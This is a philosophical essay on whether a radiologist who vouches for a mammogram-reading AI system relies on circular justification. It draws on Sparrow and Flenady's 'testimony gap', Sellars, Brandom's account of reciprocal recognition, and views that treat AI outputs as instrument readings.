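# Vouching for an AI system: is it circular to rely on one's own judgement?

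## What it means to vouch for an AI system, and how the circle arises

To vouch for an AI system is to tell other people that they can rely on its outputs, and to answer for that claim if it is wrong. Designers, manufacturers, regulators and doctors may all do this. Vouching raises a philosophical problem because the person vouching must use their own judgement to decide that the system deserves to be relied on, and anyone may then ask how good that judgement is. An honest answer tends to draw on the same judgement again, or on the word of people who get their authority from the same source as the person vouching.

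Suppose a hospital has bought a system that checks mammograms for breast cancer and labels each one suspicious or clear. Before any patient's care depends on these labels, the hospital asks one of its radiologists to sign the system off. What entitles her to do so? She did not build the system and cannot follow the computation behind its answers. But she has read many thousands of mammograms, she has watched the system at work for some months, and her colleagues think well of her.

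Her signature gives others evidence that the system is reliable, where reliability means how often a source gives true answers on a stated kind of question under stated conditions. It also makes her answerable for the claim, so she must defend it when somebody challenges it, and others can blame her if she had poor grounds for it. Either can happen without the other. A sheet of test results is evidence that nobody has to answer for, while a hospital director who signs without looking at the results takes on blame but adds no evidence about the system. Jülich (2026) makes the same distinction in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*. Jülich wants AI systems to make flat yes-or-no claims in high-stakes matters only when they can present a checkable certificate of their grounds. Such a certificate gives people something to contest, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for the claim,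 and accepting responsibility doesn't supply any grounds.

The "stated conditions" matter because a system could have a spotless record on fifty easy images and still do badly on a clinic's ordinary intake. In *Epistemic Circularity*, the philosopher Alston (1986) took a source's reliability to be its tendency to produce true beliefs in the situations where it normally functions, rather than its actual record so far. So the radiologist's signature is mostly a claim about images that nobody has read yet.

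### What a vouch adds to plain testimony

In plain testimony, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* uses the word, one person tells another something and the other accepts it. Even then, the speaker is to some extent answerable for what they say. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Exchange of Words*, a review of Richard Moran's book on the subject, gives an example. Someone who watches a friend head for the fridge, obviously after another beer, has evidence that there is beer in the fridge. If the friend says that there is beer in the fridge, the friend has also taken responsibility for the truth of what the listener comes to believe. Moran concludes that telling gives a reason of a different kind from evidence. The reviewer doubts that, since an assurance can be a distinctive kind of reason and still be evidence. The reviewer seems to be right in the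 radiologist's case, because a hospital that knows she is careful learns something about the system from her willingness to sign alone.

Vouching commits a speaker to more than telling does. Paterson (2022), in *Trusting on Another's Say-So*, defines it by comparison with guaranteeing. Someone who guarantees a thing, as a manufacturer guarantees a toaster, asserts that others may rely on it in a given context and commits to compensating them if it fails. Someone who vouches for a person asserts, from first-hand acquaintance, that others may trust that person in a given context, and commits to suffering a penalty in proportion to those others' losses. For example, a friend might vouch for Sam as a cat-sitter, putting their friendship with Sam at stake if the cat comes to harm. A guarantee loses its force when the stakes are high, since no payment makes up for a death, but someone who vouches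 has still put something of their own at risk alongside the listener.

On Paterson's definition, nobody can vouch for an AI system that reads mammograms, because one can vouch only for agents. Listeners will charitably interpret an attempt to do so as a guarantee. The radiologist's signature does not quite fit either description. She signs for a thing, as with a guarantee, but she does not promise to compensate a woman whose cancer the system misses. She stakes her professional reputation, which is closer to vouching. The literature on AI uses "vouch" in this looser sense.

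Two of Paterson's observations still hold after the loosening. The first is that a voucher has to speak from their own experience, which is why it sounds odd for each person in a chain to vouch only because the previous one did. A radiologist who has only read the manufacturer's brochure has no experience of her own to vouch from. The second is that trusting someone to vouch differs from trusting them with the task. A friend who is terrible with animals can still vouch for Sam. Reading mammograms and judging a mammogram reader are likewise separate skills, but a radiologist will probably judge the machine by reading images herself, and much of the circularity comes from this.

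### The testimony gap

The fullest argument that somebody has to sign at all comes from Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*. They begin from what they describe as a near consensus in AI ethics that machines cannot be morally responsible for what they do. They admit that their own reason for believing this is contentious. They argue that holding someone responsible makes sense only where we could tell real remorse from a false show of it, which we do by faces, bodies and tones of voice. Nothing would count as discovering that a filing cabinet felt remorse, for example. But the rest of their argument needs only the conclusion that machines cannot be morally responsible, which a reader may accept for other reasons.

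The next step comes from the American philosopher Robert Brandom, who treats assertion as an act like any other. The speaker commits to defending the claim with reasons and accepting what follows from it. In Brandom's example, a two-year-old walks confidently into a room and announces that the house is on fire, with no idea that this is a reason to grab a favourite toy and run. The child has said the words without grasping what they commit a speaker to. If an assertion is an act that its author must answer for, and a machine cannot answer for its acts, then a machine cannot assert anything. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that the mammogram system's apparent reports are not testimony, and that they are "evidentially worthless" unless a human being vouches for the machine.

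They call this the testimony gap, after the responsibility gap, an older worry that a machine may do harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. They think people overlook the testimony gap because some human has already vouched in almost every real case. A patient who believes she is relying on the machine is relying on the radiologist, or on whoever the radiologist relied on.

"Evidentially worthless" looks too strong, given an example that Sparrow and Flenady themselves take from Brandom. A parrot has been trained to squawk "That is red!" in front of red things, and it does so reliably. Brandom allows that a listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, just as one can infer something from a photocell. By that standard, a system that reads mammograms reliably would seem to supply evidence whether or not anyone vouches for it. Sparrow and Flenady reply that a person still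 has to watch the outputs, conclude that they track something, and assert beliefs on that basis, and that this person is then responsible. Their reply requires a human, but it also suggests that the human could simply be the user, who draws the inference and takes responsibility for it without anyone else vouching for the system. Some philosophers hold that machines need no human voucher at all.

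Finally, someone who vouches for a system owes others reasons for relying on it. Suppose the system clears a woman who turns out to have cancer, and a review panel asks the radiologist why she relied on it. She replies that the machine said so. In a footnote, Sparrow and Flenady analyse this reply using the philosopher John McDowell's distinction between justification and exculpation. The radiologist is asking to be excused, but she hasn't shown that the output deserved belief. To show that, she would have to give her reasons for considering the machine reliable, such as how it did on earlier cases and how closely those cases resembled this one.

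McDowell drew the distinction in a discussion of perception. According to Byrne's *Spin Control* (1996), he held that a brute impact of the world on our senses could leave us "exempt from blame" for a belief without giving us a reason for it, since we must be able to put a reason into words, at least minimally. Byrne asks what would be so bad about doing without such reasons if reliable causes linked our beliefs to the facts anyway. The question has some force for perception but less for the hospital, which asked for a person who could defend the system. A reliable cause that she cannot describe would not help her in front of a panel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* records a similar point from a wider debate. Excuses and justifications can both shield a person from blame, but some philosophers insist that an excuse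 falls short of a justification. So the radiologist could be blameless and still have lacked good grounds for signing.

### Who may vouch, and where the circle comes in

Sparrow and Flenady think that, in most circumstances, a person who vouches for a machine needs some way of telling whether its outputs match the facts, but she need not be able to explain its inner workings. It may be enough that she has observed it to be reliable over time and that her peers credit her with sound judgement. Her capacity to take part in practices of giving reasons matters most in deciding whether she qualifies to vouch, which no technical specification can settle. This capacity usually depends on her place among other people, such as her membership of a professional association or a track record from past dealings. The wider community may accept her vouching and may later withdraw that acceptance, much as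 judges revise precedent, so they think people can only plaster over the testimony gap.

The practices of giving reasons therefore establish both the voucher's reliability and the legitimacy of any further justification she offers for her judgement about the machine. Sparrow and Flenady add in brackets that "a certain amount of circularity is inevitable here", but they don't discuss it further. The view of authority behind the remark comes from Brandom and Wilfrid Sellars. Sellars placed knowledge in what he called the space of reasons, the space "of justifying and being able to justify what one says" (quoted in McDowell 2000, *Reason and Nature*).

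A circle might be inevitable. When the panel asks the radiologist how she knows that the system is reliable, she says that she compared its answers with her own. When asked how she knows that her own are any good, she says that colleagues have reviewed her work. The panel can ask the same about the colleagues, and since there are only so many of them, the questions either stop at someone whom nobody has checked or come back to someone already on the list. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* gives the general form of this problem, which goes back to the ancient sceptics and is called the problem of the criterion. Suppose we may trust a source only once we know that it is reliable, and can know that only by knowing that some of its answers are true. To check those answers we need another source, which also needs checking, and with a finite number of sources we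 must eventually reuse one.

### Vicious and benign circles

An argument is epistemically circular when it supports the reliability of a source with premises that came from that same source. In Alston's example, a person believes, by sight, that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. The obvious way to check is to go and look, but that uses the senses to check the senses. A camera does not help, because someone has to look at the photograph. Alston distinguishes this from logical circularity, in which the conclusion itself appears among the premises ("p, therefore p"). An argument that lists many correct sightings and concludes that eyesight is reliable is not logically circular, but it is epistemically circular if people relied on eyesight to establish that the sightings were correct.

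A circle is vicious if it prevents the conclusion from being justified, and benign if it does not. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* offers some clear cases, though real ones can be hard to sort. Consulting a crystal ball about its own reliability is foolish, and trusting a witness solely because the witness claims to be reliable is dogmatic. But when a witness gives a rich body of testimony, using it critically to judge the witness's reliability can be benign. The radiologist explaining herself to her colleagues is more like this last witness than like the crystal ball, provided that they listen critically.

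The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes having justification from being able to convince a doubter. A circular argument might justify its author's belief and still fail to persuade someone who distrusts the source, because that person will distrust the premises as well. This may be a minor inconvenience for someone who holds the belief privately, but it is a serious limitation for a voucher, who is trying to convince others.

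Whether a circle does damage also depends on what justification requires, which internalists and externalists dispute. Internalists hold that justification depends wholly on factors internal to the believer, often meaning factors the believer can reach by reflection. Externalists deny this, and many let justification depend partly on whether the process behind a belief is reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Laurence BonJour's story of Norman, a completely reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he has this power. One day Norman believes, correctly, that the President is in New York City. BonJour thinks the belief is unjustified, and externalists can either dispute that or deny that their theories imply that it is justified. The dispute matters for circles because, on a simple externalist view, a person can gain justified beliefs from a reliable source before knowing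 that it is reliable, and may then use those beliefs as evidence of its reliability.

A radiologist who could unerringly recognise good systems, but had no idea how, would be in Norman's position. An externalist might accept that her belief in a system is justified. By Sparrow and Flenady's standard, she would still be poorly placed to vouch for it, because she could not answer a challenge. Their demand leans towards internalism, but they ask for a defence that other people can assess rather than something she can find by introspection.

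### Three circles around one radiologist

Sparrow and Flenady's bracketed remark does not distinguish between kinds of circle, and the radiologist can get into at least three.

One is a circle in the evidence. To test the system, she pulls 400 old mammograms from the archive and writes down the correct answer for each. These answers are the ground truth against which she will score the system. Suppose 20 of the images show a faint type of cancer that she has never learned to see, so she marks them as clear. A system that misses all 20 loses no marks, while a better system that catches them is scored as raising 20 false alarms. The score she reports as accuracy therefore measures agreement with her. The same thing happens if she tests herself by rereading her own old cases. Reading mammograms is not what Alston calls a basic source, one whose reliability nobody can cogently support without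 drawing on the source itself, because biopsies, for instance, provide another check. So this circle seems partly avoidable, though somebody has to read the biopsies too.

There may also be a circle in the radiologist's standing, one that doesn't involve images. The hospital accepts her signature because other radiologists regard her as a sound judge. Their opinion carries weight because their own colleagues, including her, regard them as sound; she may have sat on the board that certified two of them. Alston's definition does not strictly cover this, because people here are conferring authority on one another rather than arguing from premises to a conclusion. Better test data would not remove the circle, because somebody needs the authority to say which test counts. Sparrow and Flenady seem to mean mainly this circle, but they also mention a track record, which brings in the evidence as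 well. A radiologist has a record of sound judgement only if someone, probably a colleague, judged her earlier judgements to be sound.

The system can start to influence the radiologist's judgement only once it is in use. Suppose that for a year she sees its marks on each image before forming her own view. Gradually, she learns to notice what it marks and overlook what it doesn't. When the hospital asks her to renew her signature at the end of the year, she reports in good faith that she and the system now agree more often. Her colleagues still think highly of her, and she doesn't realise that the way she reads images has changed. Their agreement would have risen even if neither had become better at finding cancer.

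## The view that a voucher's authority comes from their place among people who give reasons

Sparrow and Flenady think that a radiologist can have as much authority as anyone does, even when her standing comes from her colleagues and part of theirs comes from her. They draw on Sellars, who argued in the 1950s that even the simplest report of what a person sees has authority only within a practice of giving reasons. Brandom, building on Sellars, argued that people confer this authority on one another. If both are right, everyone who knows anything is in the radiologist's position, and critics who want a voucher with a purer kind of authority are asking for something that nobody has.

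### What gives a report its authority

In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Sellars attacked the idea that knowledge rests on facts that a person could each know without knowing anything else. Plain observations such as "This is green" are the best candidates for such facts. They do not seem to rest on any argument, yet people treat them as the final test of their other beliefs. Sellars asked what gives reports of this kind their authority.

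One answer compares the observer to a thermometer. If someone has acquired a tendency to say "This is green" when, and only when, they are looking at a green object in standard conditions, anyone who knows this can infer from the remark that something green is there. Sellars thought that a report's authority could consist only in this. He added that a report may be correct as a piece of behaviour that "it is reasonable to sanction and support" in a given linguistic community, so his account involves the community from the start.

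But people can also infer the temperature from a thermometer, and nobody says that the thermometer knows the temperature. Sellars therefore added the stricter condition that the speaker must recognise the report's authority. To do so, the speaker must be able to infer from the remark, as listeners do, that a green object is present. This inference requires the concepts of green, of saying "This is green" and of standard conditions. In Sellars's example, Jones can know by looking that something is green only if he also knows that his saying so is a reliable sign of something green.

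An accurate mammogram system meets the condition about authority, since readers can infer something about the patient from the label "suspicious". It doesn't meet the condition about recognition if all it does is attach labels. A voucher can meet that second condition because she knows how the labels relate to cancers and under what conditions, so she can draw the inference and defend it. This is perhaps the most sympathetic way to understand why Sparrow and Flenady think a human being must vouch for the machine.

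Sellars saw that his stricter condition seems to lead to a regress. Jones's knowledge that his reports are reliable is general knowledge, of the form "X is a reliable symptom of Y". Empiricists had traditionally held that people learn such generalisations by first observing many particular cases. But if Jones can't know any particular case by observation until he knows that he is reliable, he needs earlier observations to learn that, and no observation could be the first. Similarly, the radiologist can know by looking that an image shows cancer only if she knows that she reads images well, and she learned that from earlier images.

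His reply depends on the view that when people say someone knows something, they are placing the person's claim in the space of reasons, which means treating it as something the person can justify, rather than describing an event in the person's head. Past events can help justify a claim now even if they didn't count as knowledge when they happened. Jones must now be able to cite past occasions on which he said "This is green" and the thing was green, and he must now know from memory that it was, but he need not have known it at the time. A trainee radiologist, for instance, might call an image suspicious on little more than a hunch and learn a week later that the biopsy found cancer. She didn't know that the patient had cancer when she spoke, but ten years later she can still cite the case, along with hundreds of others, as evidence that her judgement is reliable.

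This solves the regress in time, but a circle remains. Jones's memory that the things were green must itself count as knowledge, and by Sellars's standard it can do so only if Jones also knows other things, including general facts about what is a sign of what. So the particular cases support his belief that he is reliable, but he knows those cases partly because he has beliefs of that kind. Sellars accepted this mutual dependence, writing that other empirical claims rest on observation reports in one logical dimension and that the reports rest on those claims in another. He rejected the picture of knowledge as an elephant standing on a tortoise, because it leaves open what the tortoise stands on, and the picture of a serpent with its tail in its mouth, because it leaves open where the serpent begins. Both pictures are static, whereas he concluded that empirical knowledge is rational because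 it is a self-correcting enterprise that "can put any claim in jeopardy, though not all at once".

A hospital department can work this way. One month it checks its radiologists' readings against biopsies, and the next it sends a batch of biopsy slides to a second laboratory because the readings have made somebody doubt the first laboratory's results. It cannot doubt everything at once, and it doesn't have to. But Sellars's answer depends on the corrections actually taking place. An error shared across the department might survive every round of checks, for example if the radiologists and the pathologists had learned from the same mistaken textbook.

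### The expert who distrusted her own eye

Brandom thinks that Sellars asked too much of the individual speaker. He gives a counterexample in "Insights and Blindspots of Reliabilism", a chapter of *Articulating Reasons* (2000). An expert on Central American pottery has learned over many years to tell Toltec fragments from Aztec ones by looking. She cannot name any feature she goes by, and she distrusts these impressions too much to report them to colleagues without first examining the fragment under a microscope and running chemical tests. Her colleagues have noticed that her first impressions are nearly always right. When the tests confirm one of them, Brandom thinks, her colleagues may reasonably say that she already knew the fragment was Toltec before she took out the microscope.

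If so, a person can know something without being able to justify it or believing that they are reliable on the subject. This is the central insight of reliabilism, which holds that a true belief can amount to knowledge because a reliable process produced it. Brandom accepts this insight, but he points out that the expert's colleagues do recognise her reliability. He keeps Sellars's idea that authority depends on recognition, while allowing that recognition to come from other people.

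The expert's eye is an excellent source, but she would be a very poor voucher for it. If a museum asked her whether it could rely on her first impressions, she would say no. Her colleagues could vouch for her eye, since they have watched it for years and could describe its record to anyone who challenged them. So Brandom's relaxation of Sellars's condition works for knowing but not for vouching. The colleagues are in roughly the same position with the expert's eye as the radiologist is with the mammogram system, since neither the colleagues nor the radiologist can say which features the source responds to. But the colleagues could check the expert's eye against the microscope and the chemicals, which did not depend on anyone's eye for pottery. A radiologist who has compared the system only with her own readings has no such independent check.

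According to Brandom, when the colleagues call the expert reliable, they are accepting an inference from "she says that it is Toltec" to "it is Toltec". Accepting this reliability inference is all there is to treating someone as a reliable reporter. He analyses the attribution of knowledge in a similar way. Colleagues who say that she knows the fragment is Toltec attribute to her a belief, which he calls a commitment, and entitlement to hold it. They also commit themselves to the claim, because nobody can say that she knows it is Toltec while doubting that it is.

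Calling a machine reliable therefore always involves making a commitment as well as describing the machine. A regulator who calls the mammogram system reliable for routine screening makes a commitment about every image to which the inference applies. Because real systems make mistakes, the conclusion usually has to be weaker than "this woman has cancer", such as "she probably has cancer" or "she needs a second test". The regulator has to answer for the weaker conclusion too, and for having chosen it.

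Some reliabilists have hoped that an account of knowledge could do without reasons. Brandom replies that the pottery expert can know without giving reasons because the people around her can give them. If everyone were in her position on every subject, people would respond correctly to pots, plants and weather, but nobody could offer a reason or ask for one. Nobody could treat anybody else as reliable either, since that means drawing an inference. Brandom thinks that these people would not even have beliefs. Iron reliably rusts in the damp and the trained parrot in his example reliably squawks at red things, but neither believes anything, because neither can use its response as a premise. Reliability can therefore take the place of reasons only in particular cases, against a background of people who give them.

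The claim about belief is the more contentious part. It depends on Brandom's theory of meaning, on which a claim gets its content from what follows from it and from what counts for or against it. Philosophers who think beliefs get their content by representing the world could allow that this silent community has plenty of beliefs, and perhaps knowledge. But they could still agree that its members can't vouch for a source, because none of them could tell another that it deserves to be relied on and defend that claim when challenged.

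Brandom also doubts that the facts alone settle whether someone is reliable. He uses an example made famous by Alvin Goldman, in which a man looks at a real barn and believes it is a barn. The man doesn't know that the county is full of painted barn fronts that would have fooled him. Judged by his accuracy across the county, he looks unreliable. Brandom then supposes that the county lies in a state where almost all the barns are real, so that the man is reliable when judged across the state. A wider region could reverse the verdict again, and nothing about the man or the barn determines which area to use.

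The same thing can happen with mammograms. Suppose the system labels 97% of the images from a hospital's new scanner correctly, but only 70% of those from its old one, and the new scanner takes nine of every ten images. The system's overall accuracy is then 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 70%, or 94.3%. A woman whose image came from the old scanner could fairly ask which figure applies to her. If she is also under 50, there may be another figure for younger women on the old scanner, perhaps based on a dozen cases.

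Zalabardo (2017), in *Inferentialism and knowledge*, disputes the conclusion that Brandom draws from this problem. Zalabardo defends the view that a belief that does not rest on inference is knowledge if it tracks the truth, with tracking defined in terms of conditional probabilities, and argues that Brandom's version of the problem does not refute this view. Whether Zalabardo or Brandom is right, the hospital needs a person's judgement. Even if objective probabilities determine which figure is right for the woman with the old image, somebody has to find that figure, decide that the evidence for it is good enough and tell the people who will rely on it.

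### Who certifies the people who attribute reliability?

If the pottery expert's colleagues accept the reliability inference on her behalf, one may ask what qualifies them to do so. Brandom thinks their acceptance is another commitment, which other people can assess in the same way. Fossen's *Politicizing Brandom's Pragmatism* describes the model behind this, which Brandom calls deontic scorekeeping ("deontic" refers to what people must or may do). Everyone in a conversation keeps track of what each speaker, including themselves, is committed to and entitled to claim, and nobody keeps an official score. One colleague may judge the expert reliable, while another judges that colleague too quick to trust people.

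In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom denies that every claim has to earn its entitlement before anybody can use it, which would make this regress endless. He describes entitlement as having a default-and-challenge structure. Many ordinary claims have entitlement by default, and a speaker who makes one has to defend it only when somebody raises a proper challenge. The challenge is itself a move in the practice, so the challenger may also have to give reasons for the doubt. A radiologist has nothing to answer when a doctor merely asks how she can be sure of anything, but if the doctor says that she missed two cancers in March, she must either explain the two cases or claim less for herself.

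The chain of checks therefore stops wherever nobody has a good reason to continue it. This seems right as an account of how people argue, but it is less reassuring about new technology, because the claims people are entitled to make by default are mostly ones that others have had many chances to challenge. Radiologists have been reading mammograms for decades, and they have learned of their mistakes when patients came back. Hardly anyone has comparable experience of judging whether an AI system reads mammograms well. A radiologist may therefore deserve the benefit of the doubt about an image but not yet about the system, even though she probably uses the same skills to judge both.

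If the hospital wrote down a rule for who may vouch, somebody would still have to judge how to apply it. Suppose the rule says that a radiologist may sign for a system once she has tested it on a representative sample of the hospital's images. Somebody has to decide whether a given sample is representative, and if the hospital adds a rule for that, somebody has to apply the new rule correctly too. Salis (2019), in *Implicit Norms*, sets out the general form of this regress, which comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein. If following any rule correctly meant consulting a further rule for applying it, nobody could ever follow one. Brandom concludes that explicit rules depend on norms that are implicit in what people do. A person grasps such a norm by being able to tell correct performances from incorrect ones in practice, as someone who can ride a bicycle does, and other people's assessments help to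 make the distinction.

This is the best argument for Sparrow and Flenady's claim that no technical specification can settle who is fit to vouch. Most hospitals would be wise to have a specification, but people must interpret it, and their skill in doing so can't come wholly from a specification. The argument doesn't show that the interpreters must be radiologists or that any particular group of them is competent.

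### Reciprocal recognition and the common law

Brandom's account of how people acquire the right to assess each other draws on the German philosopher Hegel. In *PreHegelian Stages in the History of Normativity*, he presents Hegel as holding that individual selves and their communities come into being together, as people recognise one another's authority to hold others responsible. Sparrow and Flenady explain the idea with Brandom's example of a chess player. I may consider myself a good player, but whether I have that status depends on whether I am recognised as one by people whom I recognise as able to tell, because I think they are good at chess. If they refuse, I ought to revise my opinion of myself.

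Sparrow and Flenady argue that another person's agreement can lend authority to a claim only if the speaker has also accepted that person's right to disagree, criticise or dismiss it. A radiologist who treats her colleagues as competent only when they praise her gets no authority from their praise. Reciprocal recognition therefore differs from an exchange of compliments, at least where the people involved do sometimes refuse to agree with each other.

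Chess is an easy case, however, because the players also have results. Two weak players who admire each other's game will find out how good they are when they enter a tournament. Results reach radiologists more slowly and less completely. A woman whose cancer was missed may not fall ill for a year or more, and by then she may be at another hospital. Where results are scarce, people deciding whom to recognise have little to go on except who has been recognised before.

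Brandom uses British and American common law, in which judges make law by deciding cases, to show how such a practice could correct itself over time, and Sparrow and Flenady borrow the model. A judge with a new case decides what the existing norm requires and is accountable to earlier decisions, which count as precedents. The judge may depart from precedent but has to justify the departure to future judges, who may declare it illegitimate. Their decisions are open to the same assessment, so no judge has the last word.

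On this model, the hospital's acceptance of an AI system is something like a precedent. It entitles people to rely on the outputs for now, but later experience may show that accepting the system was a mistake. The circularity in the radiologist's authority is less troubling when it is spread over time. Her colleagues gave her authority last year on the evidence they had then, and next year different colleagues, knowing more, may take it away. If she sat on the board that certified some of them, they will judge her with better information than she had when she judged them.

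The comparison with common-law judges is limited because their authority does not come only from one another. They owe their office to the state, and legislatures can overrule them. Judges also usually publish their reasons, which later judges can examine and reject. If a hospital files the radiologist's signature without a record of the cases she tested or how she interpreted the failures, her successors will have nothing to review. She would have to write something closer to a judgment that sets out her grounds and includes the doubtful cases.

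### Can a community recognise bad judges?

People can give standing to someone who doesn't deserve it. Of the 400 archive mammograms discussed earlier, 20 show a faint type of cancer. Suppose that everyone in the department marks those 20 as clear and reads the rest correctly, while a newcomer from another hospital reads all 400 correctly. If the department uses its own consensus as the ground truth, its members score 100% and the newcomer scores 95%, when in fact the newcomer is 100% accurate and the members are 95% accurate. When the department chooses someone to vouch for the new system, it will in good conscience pass over the newcomer, who is the only person who can see what is wrong with the system.

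Recognition can make somebody a board member, as it can make a piece of paper money, because being a board member is largely a matter of being treated as one, but it cannot make anybody good at finding cancer. When Sparrow and Flenady write that practices of reason-giving "establish" a voucher's reliability, they must mean that people use these practices to find out whether a voucher is reliable. If they meant that the practices make a voucher reliable, they would be wrong about the 20 images. But if the practices are a way of finding out, people who use them can also get the answer wrong, as they did in this department.

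Fossen reports that, for Brandom, every participant distinguishes from their own point of view between what is correct and what people, including themselves, take to be correct. They all draw this distinction, but they disagree about which particular claims are correct. Brandom rejects the idea that a claim is correct when the community as a whole takes it to be, because we could then make no sense of a whole community being mistaken. He also refuses to leave correctness to each individual, since individuals could then never be mistaken either.

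People can draw this distinction in ordinary language. Suppose the newcomer is describing how a colleague, Dr Lee, read one of the faint images. The newcomer could say that Lee believes that the image is clear, which reports the belief in terms Lee would accept. Or the newcomer could say of a cancer that Lee believes it to be harmless tissue. Philosophers call the first kind of report de dicto and the second de re. The de re report describes the object as the newcomer takes it to be, so it contains both Lee's opinion and the newcomer's correction of it. Brandom holds that people who can talk in this way can treat one another's beliefs as views of a single world, and can make sense of the thought that everyone, themselves included, has misread an image.

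This answers the charge that he has made the majority infallible, since the newcomer who disagrees with the whole department may be right. But the account doesn't help anyone find out who is right, which a patient would probably want to know. Fossen quotes Brandom's remark that "there is never any final answer to what is correct", and stresses that there is no viewpoint above the participants from which to decide between them.

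Fossen does think the account leaves room for criticism of entire practices. Fossen calls some practices farcical, meaning that people treat them merely as if they gave rise to genuine commitments and entitlements. An example would be a board that certifies every applicant who pays the fee. Although the board has members, minutes and signatures, a critic can still say that its certificates entitle nobody to anything. The department that missed the faint cancers is a harder case because its members are sincere. They listen to objections and follow their procedures, so the newcomer has to show that they are mistaken, which is more difficult than showing that they are pretending.

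In *Making it Implicit* (2003), Anandi Hattiangadi raises a deeper difficulty about whether attitudes could create any standards at all. The difficulty concerns Brandom's order of explanation. He explains a person's normative status, such as being right or having the right to do something, by other people's attributing it to them. He explains the attributing by practical attitudes, and those attitudes by dispositions to impose sanctions. His story begins with creatures that have no concepts and that punish one another by, for instance, hitting each other with sticks. Yet Brandom himself rejects theories that explain correctness by dispositions, arguing that whatever people tended to do would then count as right.

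Hattiangadi imagines two of these creatures, Emma and John. John points at something and says "that's red", and some time later Emma punishes him. She might have held him to a commitment to deny that the thing is blue, or to a commitment to deny that it is "grue". The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented this term, which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to other things if they are blue. Emma's behaviour fits both commitments, and she can't have one of them in mind because she has no concepts yet. If Brandom says she does have concepts, he has to explain what makes her use of them correct, and the regress of rules begins again.

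The philosopher Gideon Rosen raises a related objection in *Who Makes the Rules around Here?* (1997). As Hattiangadi summarises it, we cannot make sense of the idea that taking something to be correct comes first and makes it correct. Hattiangadi grants that money works in some such way, but points out that theories of money can assume that people already have thoughts about money. Brandom, however, is trying to explain how thoughts get their content in the first place. *From Practical Attitude to Normative Status*, a defence of Brandom, acknowledges that he seems unlikely to succeed at first sight, since dispositions alone seem to produce regular behaviour and not norms.

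Salis replies that Hattiangadi has misunderstood the sanctions. A blow with a stick imposes a norm because it changes somebody's status within a practice where each party takes account of what the other expects, not because it hurts. Removing the radiologist's right to sign is a clear example, since it need not cause her pain or cost her money, and it makes sense only to people who already understand what signing is. This describes sanctions in a hospital well, but it is less convincing as a reply about Emma and John. Mutual expectations must be expectations of something, and Hattiangadi asked how theirs could be about blue when they fit grue equally well. Salis answers that norms go "all the way down", which amounts to denying that anyone can build norms from materials that contain none.

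Sparrow and Flenady probably don't need to settle this argument. Hattiangadi's objection is about where norms first came from, while the members of a review panel already have a language and can tell the radiologist whether they are censuring her for testing the system badly or for failing to report a fault. If the objection succeeds, Sparrow and Flenady lose Brandom's explanation of why recognition confers authority. They could still observe that recognition does confer authority among people who reason together, but they would have to take the existence of standards for granted.

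The department with the unseen cancers is a more pressing problem for them. They answer that recognition can always be revoked, so the department's mistake need not be permanent. How much this helps depends on what would prompt the revocation. On the default-and-challenge model, a challenger needs some standing to be heard, and the people who can grant it are the ones whose judgement is in doubt. The newcomer says that 20 of the archive images show cancer. The department looks up the newcomer's score, sees 95% against everyone else's 100%, and concludes that the newcomer tends to raise false alarms. It has followed the practice and become more confident in its error. Even if revocation later restores the newcomer's standing, it can't undo the harm to women whose treatment started a year late.

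The department needs evidence that does not depend on its members' opinions of one another. Some of the 20 women will eventually come back with a lump, and their return could provide it. Sparrow and Flenady's view gives these women a role, since they hold that everyone who may rely on an AI system should be in a position to assess how others use it. They discuss predictive policing, the use of machine learning to direct police work, and deny that the experts who can testify that a system works "reliably" should alone decide whether the police go on using it. In the hospital, a patient who has never read a mammogram would likewise have the standing to challenge the radiologist's signature. The department would still have to treat her return as evidence about its readings, and not as one unlucky case.

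## The view that machines need no human voucher

When a woman whose mammogram was marked as clear comes back with a lump, the lump is evidence that somebody misread her image, whether or not anyone vouches for it. Some philosophers think the outputs of an AI system can support beliefs in much the same way, just because they correlate with the facts. Others think an AI system could have standing of its own, and so might answer for its own outputs. If either group is right, the hospital doesn't need the radiologist's signature, and perhaps nobody need worry about whether the radiologist's vouching is circular.

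### AI systems as instruments

People learn the temperature from a thermometer without supposing that anyone has told them. The philosopher Ernest Sosa analysed such beliefs in a 2006 essay, and Grindrod (2019), in *Computational Beliefs*, extends the analysis to machine learning. An instrument's "deliverance" is the proposition that it presents as true, as its makers designed it to do. For Sosa, a deliverance is reliable only if the instrument's construction and situation ensure that "not easily would it then deliver any falsehood in that field". A thermometer in direct sunlight can fail this condition without being broken. So can a good mammogram system, if a hospital's scanners differ from those that produced its training images.

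Grindrod denies that such outputs are testimony, because an app has no beliefs and no intention to communicate. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds that most theories of testimony exclude machines on similar grounds. Freiman also discusses the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker, who calls automated train announcements "fake testimony" because nobody is making a statement. Yet Fricker thinks a passenger who learns that a machine produced the announcement has no less reason to believe it.

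This looks like a counterexample to Sparrow and Flenady, who hold that a machine's outputs are worthless as evidence unless a human being vouches for them. They could reply that passengers know a railway company runs the loudspeakers. The same voice from a loudspeaker of unknown origin would be poor evidence about the trains. Grindrod describes a similar case, in which an app appears on Bertrand's phone and begins reporting that people have read his journal articles and whether they enjoyed them. Nothing indicates who made the app or how it works. Grindrod thinks, plausibly, that Bertrand has no right to believe the reports until he has a positive reason to think them reliable.

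Sosa agrees about instruments in general. He thinks people may accept what their senses deliver by default, but need "a rational basis" for accepting what their instruments deliver. Grindrod suggests that a user could get this basis from repeated use, from somebody's word or from knowing that a company would not have released the product if it didn't work. Repeated use is enough for a driver who checks a traffic app and soon sees the road. It doesn't help a patient who has a mammogram every few years and may never learn whether the system labelled it correctly. She has to take somebody's word for it, and that person is vouching for the system.

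The radiologist is better placed, since she can test the system. But Sosa's default probably does not cover how she tests it. Anyone with normal eyesight is entitled to believe by default that there is a white patch on the image, but not that the patch is a cancer. The radiologist learned to see cancers, and she needs some reason to think she learned well.

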